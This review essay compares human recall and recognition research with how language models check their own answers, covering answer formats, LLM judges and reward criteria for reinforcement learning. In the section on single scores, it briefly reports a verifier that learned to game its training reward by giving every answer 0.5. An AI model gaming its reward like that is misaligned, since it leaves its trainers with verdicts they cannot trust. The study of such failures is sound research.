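The match in meaning can't be the whole explanation. In a later experiment from *Encoding specificity revisited*, people studied pairs of words and later produced the targets in response to new words. When the studied pair had contrasting meanings, such as groom–WOMAN, they recognised 53% of the targets they had produced in response to another contrasting word, such as "man", but only 32% of those produced in response to a word with a similar meaning, such as "female". When the studied pair had similar meanings, such as milkmaid–WOMAN, they recognised 46%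 of the targets after either kind of word.

Recognition can also fail when people have not studied a list. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (1978), 54 students were given 32 surnames and circled those they recognised as belonging to someone famous before 1950. They then received first names and short descriptions of the famous people and filled in the surnames. They had not circled 53.4% of the surnames they supplied. Someone might pass over "Shaw" but be able to complete "George Bernard". This task is more like asking a language model a factual question than a word-list test is, because the answer comes from general knowledge. One explanation for the failure is that a common surname is linked to several entries in memory, so "Shaw" alone may bring to mind a neighbour instead of the playwright.

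The same article gives a formula that Tulving and Sandor Wiseman had fitted to 40 experimental conditions. If people recognise a share *p* of all the words, then

share of recallable words that they recognise = *p* + 0.5(*p* − *p*²)

When *p* is 50%, this comes to 62.5%. The two-stage theory predicts 100%, and the figure would be 50% if recall and recognition were unrelated. Being able to recall a word thus makes recognizing it only somewhat more likely.

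The corresponding failure in a language model is rejecting a right answer that it wrote itself, which lowers the true positive rate in self-verification. The human explanation doesn't carry over easily. People in Tulving and Thomson's recognition test saw "water" without its cue, "whisky", but a model's verification prompt normally contains the question as well as the candidate answer, so the verifier has every cue the solver had. A model that rejects its own right answer probably does so for another reason, such as a mistake in solving the problem again.

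Tulving and Thomson's recognition test does resemble self-verification in another way. People had to choose among words they had produced themselves, so the wrong options were words that came easily to mind. A model that judges its own answers also has to reject the wrong answers it finds most plausible.

Encoding specificity better fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models could often complete a fact when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it, but not when given only a question. The models probably first learned the fact in a similar context, so that text should be a strong cue. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, though, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks with the text, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions without it. In 104 statistical comparisons, there was no significant difference between questions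 that closely followed the article's wording and more natural ones. So the cue doesn't have to repeat the original words, although the order of the two names in the question did matter.

### Familiarity and recollection

A person may be sure they know a face on a bus without remembering whose it is. Dual-process theories, which Andrew Yonelinas reviewed in 2002, call this feeling familiarity and distinguish it from recollection, the memory of a particular occasion or detail. Gardiner (1988) used a method suggested by Tulving to separate the two. People study a list of words, then mark each word they recognize "R" if they consciously remember seeing it on the list, or "K" if they know on some other basis that it was there.

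People can recognize an item by familiarity alone, but they can't do the same in free recall because they aren't shown the item. If something similar holds for models, a verifier has a source of evidence that the solver lacks. That evidence is not very reliable, since an outdated answer or a popular misconception may be as familiar as the truth. Davidson and colleagues found that models kept accepting an old answer after training had taught them a new one, as one would expect if verifiers rely on familiarity.

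No result discussed here shows that models have two separate processes. The nearest equivalent may be the difference between judging a statement quickly, from the probability of a single word, and judging it after writing down related facts. But a model can write "I remember that" before a false statement as easily as before a true one.

### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

Two people with equally good memories can score differently on a yes/no test because one of them says yes more readily. Signal detection theory separates memory from this tendency. It assumes that every item produces some degree of familiarity, that studied items produce more on average, and that a person says yes to anything above a threshold. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the averages for studied and new items, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, gives the position of the threshold, and a negative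 *c* means a bias towards yes:

*d*′ = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR)

*c* = −½ (*z*(TPR) + *z*(FPR))

TPR is the share of studied items that the person accepts, and FPR is the share of new items that the person accepts. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Both formulas assume that familiarity is normally distributed with the same spread for studied and new items.

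Measured sensitivity in a recognition test depends on the false items. *Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) reprints results from an experiment by Tulving in which people accepted 78% of the words from a list they had just studied, 8% of unrelated new words, and 15% of new words strongly associated with words on the list. The sensitivity measure *d*′ is 2.18 with the unrelated words as false items and 1.81 with the associated words. *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) used a false item that was even harder to reject. People studied 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all associated with one missing word, "sleep". They wrote down the missing word 40% of the time in free recall, and they often claimed to recognise it too.

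For a language model, a wrong candidate answer corresponds to the false item, and the tendency to accept any candidate is the response bias. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true candidates and from 46% to 57% for false ones. This raises *d*′ from 0.65 to 1.16 and moves *c* from −0.23 to −0.76. By these measures, the model became better at telling true candidates from false ones, but also much more inclined to accept candidates in general. These figures are rough because they average over share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, on which the model's knowledge varies widely. Davidson and colleagues report that more reasoning increased the bias towards acceptance in the GPT 5.4 models but reduced it in the Gemini 3 models.

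Some human errors do not fall near the threshold. According to *Recognition memory*, which reviews Tulving's work and adds some new experiments, people who fail to recognise a recently studied item are highly confident in that wrong verdict 15–20% of the time.

The theory also explains why forced-choice scores tend to be higher than yes/no scores. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013 and that Alice is right. GPT 5.4 accepts 80% of true scores from that period and 12% of false ones. If it judges the two claims independently, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. The other 27% or so of the time, it accepts both or neither, which doesn't settle the dispute. Tossing a coin in those cases would bring the share of all disputes settled correctly to 84%, which is the model's balanced accuracy.

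A forced choice can instead use the difference in familiarity between the two candidates, even when both are above or both are below the threshold. Signal detection theory predicts that the right candidate will be chosen with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z*. For GPT 5.4, *d*′ is about 2.02, so the prediction is 92%. A study that asks the model to choose between two answers will therefore usually report a higher score than one that asks for a separate verdict on each, even if the model's knowledge is the same.

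### Common and rare words

People generally recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better. When asked which words were on a list they studied, they accept a larger share of the rare words that were on it than of the common ones, and a smaller share of the rare words that weren't. This pattern is called the word-frequency mirror effect. A likely reason is that people meet common words so often that these words seem familiar whether or not they were on the list.

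Calderon and colleagues found that models recall rare facts less well than popular ones, and Davidson and colleagues found that models also judge poorly covered facts less well. The second result isn't directly comparable to the human effect, which it seems to reverse, because the studies vary different things. People in the human experiments see common and rare words equally often during study, whereas models have probably read about rare facts less often. A closer comparison would train a model on invented facts, some with common words as answers and some with rare words, and show it both kinds equally often.

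### Language models with something to study

In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) gave 19 models a study phase by training them on 600 sentences from recent blog posts that they had not seen before. The models had 125 million to 13 billion parameters. He tested recognition with a forced-choice test that used probability in place of familiarity. Each trial paired a studied sentence with a new one, and the model was correct if it gave the studied sentence a higher probability.

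After reading each sentence once, almost all the models chose the studied sentence over a new one with very high accuracy. They still did well, though slightly worse, when the new sentence was a paraphrase or replaced one word with a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Recall was harder. Given the first half of a sentence, no model came close to reproducing the rest reliably after one reading, though most did after three.

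Recognition also lasted longer than recall. Orhan continued training GPT-J-6B on sentences from news articles. The model's recall of the studied sentences fell steeply within about ten training updates, while its recognition declined much less. Davidson and colleagues later found that recall also faded before recognition for their invented facts.

The effect of the news training also depended on the false items. After GPT-J-6B had studied strings of random words, the news training sharply reduced its ability to choose them over new ordinary sentences, because the training made ordinary sentences more probable. When only the false items were changed, to new strings of random words, the model still had no difficulty choosing the studied strings.

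Orhan's results support the analogy, but the recognition test was much easier than the recall test. A random guess on the recognition test is right half the time, while the recall test required the model to reproduce half a sentence. Orhan also measured recognition by comparing the models' probabilities instead of asking them for an answer. An old base model that scores well on this test might still answer badly if asked whether it had seen a sentence before.

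Chauvet repeated Tulving's experiment with Mistral-7B, giving it a list of 48 words and asking whether particular words were on it. The list was in the same prompt as the question in the immediate test and at the start of a conversation in the delayed test. The table gives the percentage of words for which people and the model answered yes.

| Word in the question | People, immediate | People, delayed | Mistral-7B, immediate | Mistral-7B, delayed |
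|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the list | 78 | 71 | 100 | 46 |
| Strongly associated with a list word | 15 | 20 | 0 | 47 |
| Rhymes with a list word | 9 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Unrelated | 8 | 18 | 0 | 41 |

The perfect immediate score shows only that the model could find a word in its prompt. In the delayed test, it accepted new words as often as words from the list, so its balanced accuracy was 50%. When Chauvet asked for the words on the list one by one, in order, the model gave words from some other list, and in one run they were all fruits. He suggests that associations from pre-training outweighed the memory of the list. Alternatively, the list may have had no influence on these answers, in which case the delayed test measured guessing.

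### Differences between models and people

*Graceful forgetting* (2025) proposes that human memory stores a statistical summary of experience. Under this account, recognition means evaluating a probability distribution at the item presented, and recall means drawing a sample from that distribution. This is a theory of human memory, but a language model can perform both operations. It can calculate the probability of any string in one pass, even one it would almost never write.

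A verdict depends on more than that probability, however. A correct answer can be improbable because of its wording, as "Volvo Buses" was for Gemma 2 9B, and still be judged correct.

In most tests of human recognition, people judge whether an item was on a list they studied, not whether a statement is true. A person who saw "The capital of France is London" on the list would be right to recognise it. A model that judges facts has no such study episode to refer to, and often no record of where a claim came from. The experiment with famous surnames avoids this problem because it tests knowledge of the world instead of memory for a list.

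Testing also changes human memory. For example, seeing a name in a recognition test may make it easier to recall later. Testing a language model doesn't change its weights, so an experimenter can ask the model to answer and to judge the same question many times, in separate conversations, without one task affecting the other.

The last difference is that a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, although people do something similar when they think about related things, which may bring back a name on the tip of the tongue. Calderon and colleagues compare this with the way reasoning helps models recall stored facts. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the models did not appear to have stored, a much smaller share than for stored facts, which suggests that it mostly improves access to stored knowledge. The researchers do not claim that models remember the way people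 do, but in terms of the analogy, a solver that reasons can supply some of its own cues.

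## The form of the answer

"Format" can mean the form of the candidate answer or the form of the verdict. A solver may give an option letter, a number, a short phrase, an essay or a full written solution. A verifier may give yes or no, a score, a choice between two candidates or a written critique. Changing either form can change the measured advantage of checking over solving, even when the task stays the same. Lu and colleagues found small gains on knowledge questions, but these were also their only multiple-choice questions, so the answer format may partly explain the result.

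### What each kind of candidate offers

| Candidate | What the solver does | What the verifier gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Chooses from a list | Only the solver's choice, since the question already contains the options |
| Number | Works out a value | A value to compare with its own result |
| Short phrase | Recalls or works out a name | A name that it may recognise |
| Essay | Writes one of many acceptable texts | Claims and an argument, but usually no single right version to compare them with |
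| Full working | Writes out steps and a result | Steps to test, but also an argument that may persuade it |

On an open question, the solver has to find a candidate answer, which the verifier is then given. A model that can't recall a drug's name may still recognise it. On a multiple-choice question, the right answer is already among the options, and the solver can compare them and rule some out. Solving then includes work that would count as checking on an open question, so a separate verifier can help less.

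Choosing an option can be easier than judging options one by one. Suppose a model finds right answers more plausible than wrong ones, with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 2, and its impressions of four options are independent. If it picks the option it finds most plausible, it is right 82% of the time. If it judges each option separately, it accepts the right one and rejects the other three on at most 56% of questions, whatever its threshold.

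A bare number usually gives the verifier nothing to inspect. If the task is to solve an equation, however, the verifier can substitute the number and see whether it fits.

### Early comparisons of generating and judging

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 14 models could pick out the best of their own answers. Each model wrote several answers to every question. The score of a randomly chosen answer measured solving, and the score of the answer the model chose measured checking. A model that chose at random would get the same score on both, so the comparison needs no correction for chance.

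On average, choosing lowered accuracy by 0.76 points on GSM8K and 0.99 on TriviaQA, and raised it by 0.06 on TruthfulQA. It also lowered the average score on MT-Bench, which scores replies to instructions out of ten, by 0.06. The only statistically significant improvements were on TriviaQA, where LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA, and without it the average change there would be about +0.2 points.

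Reordering the candidates or having the models score each answer separately made little difference to the results. The choice of wrong candidates mattered much more. When the team replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, the models did much better at choosing answers than at generating them. The averages also include questions on which a model's answers were all right or all wrong, so choosing among them could not help.

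Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which had learned to fill in missing text, gained 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the usual training to predict the next token may favour generating over choosing. But the Flan models also had different training data, so this remains a guess.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write responses for 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and commonsense questions, and also choose the right response from a list. On ten datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing. Both models did so on seven.

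This doesn't show that the models chose less accurately than they wrote. The two scores also measure different things, since human graders could approve any acceptable response, while the choosing task had one right option. Scores on the choosing task depended heavily on the wrong options here too. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

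Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured whether a model's verdicts agree with its own answers. In one example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that approves everything would look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, on some tasks they asked the model for both a right and a wrong answer and checked whether it later judged each one accordingly. On others, the model chose between two texts in random order. Guessing would give 50% consistency on both kinds of task.

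| Task | Form of the verdict | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | True or false | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Changing a sum to reach a target | True or false | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Trivia questions | Choice of two | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting in a given style | Choice of two | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
| Writing as a given persona | Choice of two | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |

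The verdict took a different form in the trivia task than in arithmetic, which may partly explain why the trivia score looks surprisingly high by comparison. The scores measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model can get full marks by giving false answers and then approving them. Training Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts raised its consistency from about 60% to over 90% and made its answers and verdicts more accurate.

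### The same questions with and without options

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Nikhil Chandak et al.) compares answer formats on the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest MATH problems in open form, by choosing from options, and by judging each option separately. In the last format, the model got credit for a problem only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others.

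*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* uses Scott's π to measure how closely success in each format matches success in open form. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ordinary multiple choice, π was only 0.26, and in 85% of the mismatches the model succeeded with options but failed without them. When the model judged each option separately, π was 0.43. It passed about 50% of the problems this way, close to its 52% in open form, but the problems it passed in the two formats were only partly the same.

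Judging every option correctly was thus about as hard as solving the problem. The test is strict because a model fails the whole problem if it gets one verdict wrong. If there were four options and the errors were independent, a model would need to get about 84% of individual verdicts right to pass 50% of the problems.

The options alone can also give away the answer. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, it scored 83%. A model that sees the question may not use these clues, but these results show that a high multiple-choice score needn't reflect an ability to produce the answer.

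Removing the options from GPQA questions that had a single clear answer lowered scores by more than 20% across the models tested. Models also wrote more when they had options. They typically tried to solve the question as if it were open-ended. If their result matched no option, they tried again or went through the options one by one, so they were in effect already checking candidate answers while solving.

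In the same experiments, having a reference answer made the verifier's task much easier. On the MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3 reached a π of 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.97 with the reference. Matching isn't always easier, though. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, finding a loop in the candidate is simpler than deciding whether the candidate has the same structure as a reference network.

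### Showing the verifier the working

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges either a final answer alone or the answer with the solver's reasoning. The judges had to give a verdict immediately, without writing out any reasoning of their own. The table covers 500 questions from Natural Questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. The acceptance and rejection rates are calculated from the published shares of all answers. Each cell gives the percentage without the solver's reasoning, then with it.

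| Judge | Raw accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58 → 33 | 84 → 96 | 50 → 14 | 67 → 55 |
| GPT-4o | 74 → 74 | 89 → 83 | 70 → 71 | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63 → 76 | 91 → 75 | 55 → 77 | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 → 84 | 91 → 56 | 71 → 92 | 81 → 74 |

The reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept nearly every answer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to judge better, and the raw accuracies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose. But most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its raw accuracy just by rejecting more answers. Claude's balanced accuracy fell because it also rejected many more correct answers, and DeepSeek's rose only slightly.

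On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, the same distortion is in the opposite direction. With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's raw accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95%, but the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 60% to 13%. Only about 30 answers were wrong, so the 60% and 13% figures are rough.

Some of the influence came from how the reasoning was written. The team left the answers unchanged but inserted four true, irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

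Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect with questions about images. They changed only the explanation that accompanied each image, question and answer. On average, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when there was a plain one. With the plain explanation, they also accepted more right answers, 87.4% instead of 76.7%, so balanced accuracy changed little, from about 60% to 58.5%. In signal detection terms, the judges' threshold for acceptance fell, with no clear change in their sensitivity.

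Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. Generic text that gave no support for the answer made judges slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to. So the judges responded to the content but didn't compare it with the image carefully enough, even when they could answer the question themselves. On a set of easy questions that the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy, persuasive explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On the main questions, explanations led two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, to reject more wrong answers instead of fewer.

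Written working helps a verifier that tests the steps, but some steps are easier to test than others. *C2-Faith* (2026) plants errors in chains of reasoning. In its tests, o4-mini caught bad steps more often when they contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions and equations, than when they were built from procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute". When it missed a bad step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows".

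*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares two kinds of false argument. In ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from several worked examples, so anyone can test a false rule against those examples. Critics almost never invented objections to right answers in these puzzles. They did in programming problems, where they incorrectly traced what the program would do. A false trace can look convincing to a reader who doesn't run the program.

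### Labels, scores and written reasoning

Song and colleagues compared three forms of verdict. One is a quick label, scored by the probability of the word "Correct". In the other two, which are slower, the verifier reasons in writing before giving either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

Quick labels were less stable than reasoned verdicts. With some settings, they failed to improve the answers of medium-sized models such as Qwen-1.5 32B and Llama-3 8B, or even made them worse, while reasoned verdicts always helped models of medium size and above. Quick labels also had more extreme effects on individual questions. When Qwen-1.5 7B was trained on the answers it had approved, the GV-gap fell almost to zero after one round with quick labels and after two or three with reasoned yes-or-no verdicts.

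A less stable method can still do as well or better on average. The table gives the GV-gap in points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, using the best cut-off for each method.

| Qwen-2 model | Quick label | Reasoned yes or no | Reasoned score | Quick label and reasoned score combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.01 |
| 1.5B | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.68 |
| 7B | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 4.96 |
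| 72B | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 3.13 |

For the three smaller models, quick labels gave larger gains than either reasoned method when the cut-off was well chosen. Quick labels and reasoned scores differ both in the form of the verdict and in whether written reasoning comes first, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The two reasoned methods differ only in the form of the verdict, and neither is consistently better, so the greater stability seems to come from the reasoning rather than the scale. For three of the four models, keeping only answers that passed both the quick-label and reasoned-score tests worked better than using either test alone, which suggests that the two methods miss different errors.

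*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction also moved verifiers' F1 on the hard parts of *ProcessBench* by as much as 3 to 4 points. Some differences between studies may be no larger than that. In Cai and colleagues' study, explanations raised judges' ratings of wrong answers whether the scale ran from 0 to 1, 0 to 3 or 0 to 10, and also when the judges reasoned first.

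### Judging one answer or comparing two

A forced choice usually produces a higher score than separate verdicts, but studies disagree on whether comparing answers also gives a more useful signal.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language model as the judge while training Qwen3-1.7B on tasks without a checkable answer. The trained model did better on every reported measure when the judge compared every pair of answers than when it scored answers one at a time. But comparing every pair among *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements instead of *n*, or 28 instead of 8 for eight answers. When the judge compared each answer with only one other, chosen at random, the benefit was smaller and one measure got worse, so some of the improvement may come from the extra judgements.

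Single scores can also cause problems in training. *V1* (2026) describes a verifier that learned to hedge by giving every answer 0.5, midway between 0 for wrong and 1 for right. To prevent this, the team rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the correct one.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found the opposite when models rated political texts for qualities such as grandstanding. Single scores tended to agree with people's judgements better than comparisons did, and cost less. Comparisons helped only when the researchers trained models on them. Other information given to the judge may matter as much as the form of its verdict. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open models scored texts one at a time, and people preferred the higher-scoring text 67.8% of the time. When the models also had a reference text, this rose to 73.6%.

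A judge that compares answers may also favour answers in one position. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments between a model's answers and found that the verifiers chose the first answer 56% of the time on average. They did not consider this a critical bias, but the standard deviation was 12 points, so the preference was stronger in some cases. Repeating each comparison with the order reversed exposes such a bias but doubles the computation.

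Comparison has a more basic limit, since it always produces a winner, even when both answers are wrong. It can pick the best of several answers, but a system that needs to be able to reject them all must also judge each one separately.

### Format as a predictor

Most of this evidence suggests that format changes the measured verification advantage without changing how well a model can check. Answer options raise the solver's score, a forced choice raises the verifier's score, and an explanation shifts the verifier's threshold. Any of these can widen or narrow the measured gap while the model's knowledge stays the same.

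Full working is a partial exception, because it gives the verifier steps to check that a bare answer lacks. It helps only if the verifier can test those steps and does so. The length or layout of the answer is therefore a less likely explanation for easier checking than short certificates or errors that are visible in one place.

Researchers can already use existing questions to separate the effect of format from that of stored knowledge on the knowledge datasets. Chandak's team released open-ended versions of 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions that have a single clear answer. Researchers could run the same solvers and verifiers on each question with and without its options. If verifier gain stayed small without the options, after allowing for the solvers' lower accuracy, the multiple-choice format could not be the main reason for the small gains on knowledge questions. However,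 the selected questions lean towards science and mathematics, so testing the history and law questions that depend most on recall would require a larger set.

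## Ground truth and the criteria for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

An answer key lets even a small model grade competition mathematics almost perfectly, so an available ground truth seems an obvious predictor of easy checking. But "available" can mean several things. The best-known criteria for it come from work on training and concern the people who train a model more than the model itself.

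### Three senses of ground truth

The answer to "A school buys 17 packs of 12 pens and hands out 150 pens. How many are left?" is 54 whether or not anyone has worked it out, so there is a fact of the matter. If a teacher has written 54 in an answer key, someone holds a reference answer. If a verifier receives the key along with a pupil's answer, it can see the reference answer.

A task can have a correct answer that nobody knows, such as whether an odd perfect number exists. The answer can also be known but unavailable to the verifier, as with most benchmark problems, where the experimenters withhold the reference answer. Other tasks may have no correct answer, such as deciding which of two good poems is better.

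Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, similarly distinguishes problems that are verifiable as they stand, such as a programming task that comes with its own tests, from those that are verifiable only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics, which requires an answer key. A model can run the included tests whenever it works on the task, but only the trainer has the answer key.

With an answer key, the trainer can judge a solution by comparing answers. A program only has to check whether the pupil wrote 54, not work out how many pens are left. A model without the key still has to calculate or recall the answer, or find a flaw in the working. We therefore can't use the existence of a reference answer to predict how well a model checks without it, as the uneven gains across Lu and colleagues' nine datasets showed.

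### Training on one arithmetic problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the reference answer during training. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described RLVR as the new major stage in training language models in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

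Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pens problem, and their final answers are 54, 54, 54, 64, 64, 44, 204 and 354. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with 54, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

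The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on the size of each change. It then moves to another problem and may return to this one later.

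The reward depends only on the final number, so a solution that reaches 54 by faulty reasoning counts as right. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of getting both right and wrong solutions in a group of eight is 99% for a model that solves the problem half the time, but only about 8% for one that solves it 1% of the time.

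After training, users ask new questions that have no answer key. The model may solve these more often than it did before training, but if it also has to check its answer, it still has only the problem and the answer to work from.

### Criteria for a trainable task

In July 2025, Wei proposed "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He added that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He defines a verifiable task as one that meets five criteria, which the table applies to three of his examples. Wei himself says the hexagon problem meets all five, while the entries for the other two examples are inferred from his definitions.

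| Criterion | Requirement | Adding two 900-digit numbers | Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons | Inventing a healthy diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Only if people agree on which health outcomes matter |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Yes | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since each diet needs a trial |
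| Low noise | The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution | Yes | Yes | No, many other things affect health |
| Continuous reward | Different solutions to one problem are easy to rank | Not if the score is right or wrong | Yes, by the size of the outer hexagon | Possibly, by the size of the benefit |

The hexagon problem comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. A program can test whether the 11 small hexagons overlap or stick out, then rank the valid arrangements by size. Ordinary machine learning needs to work on new problems, but here one good arrangement is enough, even if the method works only on this problem. The example shows what a system can find by searching with a good checker, which differs a little from what a model can learn by training with one.

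Wei also points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key, can make a task easier to check. Test cases do the same for programs if they cover enough situations. A list of famous Dutch soccer players is less helpful for checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a correct answer may not be on it.

In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave three criteria for the environment in which a model practises. It must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can reward each attempt. Efficiency covers roughly what Wei means by speed and scalability. Wei's list does not include resettability, which is trivial for written answers but not for physical tasks in which, for example, a robot might break a cup.

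Karpathy's *Verifiability* doesn't require everyone to agree on what is good. It lists mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos among the tasks that progress rapidly. A program can measure watching time exactly, although many people would deny that more of it is better. By Wei's first criterion, "make a video that people watch for a long time" is verifiable, but "make a good video" isn't.

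Software raises the same difficulty. In *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, Timbs accepts that compilers and tests check programs extremely well, but objects that they don't prove a system is the right one for the real world. It can therefore be easy to verify that a solution meets the task as written, even when it is hard to verify that it does what was intended.

### Problems with the evidence for the law

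Wei's criteria describe only the checker, so they don't establish whether checking is easier than solving. Adding two 900-digit numbers meets the first four because a computer can store or recalculate the sum instantly. A trainer can therefore use the task, even though checking the sum by hand takes no less work than adding the numbers.

Training on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, suggests that a model can improve by training with an answer key even where checking helps little. Lu and colleagues found little benefit from checking on GPQA. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 250 GPQA questions with the answer key, and its best score on 198 others rose from 54% to 60%. This was a single run, and choosing the best point in a run overstates the gain.

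An easy check isn't enough for training. Anyone can quickly confirm a Hamiltonian cycle, but the small model that Razin and colleagues trained to rank cycles didn't write a single valid one. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO no training signal. A continuous reward could help by ranking the failures, for instance by how many of the required links each contains. Wei suggests that averaging right-or-wrong rewards over many examples also yields a continuous reward. That average measures the model's overall performance more finely, but it doesn't rank wrong answers to the same problem.

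The law allows for such cases by covering only tasks that are possible to solve. But this requires a way to recognise those tasks other than by whether AI has solved them.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks failing the first four criteria would struggle to become popular, so this evidence is selective. If researchers publish only benchmarks that are easy to check, every solved benchmark will be easy to check, even if checkability has no effect on training. Karpathy's observation that creative and strategic tasks lag behind has a similar weakness, because progress is harder to measure on tasks without a good check.

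According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said in an April 2026 talk that a model's abilities depend partly on what laboratories choose to train on. If laboratories prefer verifiable tasks, models will improve on those tasks partly because they get more training on them. A fairer test of whether verifiability itself helps changes only the checker and keeps the task, the model and the amount of training the same. Experiments with noisy rewards do this for Wei's fourth criterion.

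### Random errors in the reward

If a checker makes its mistakes at random, a right answer receives an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one receives the false positive rate. The difference is Youden's *J*, or TPR + TNR − 1, where TNR is the true negative rate. *J* also determines whether filtering a solver's answers improves them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference affects the direction of learning. A checker that misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.6, so the average signal, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is 60% as strong as with a perfect checker.

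One of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey predicts that a model learns more slowly when *J* is positive but small, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks matched the prediction. The type of error also mattered. With *J* at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

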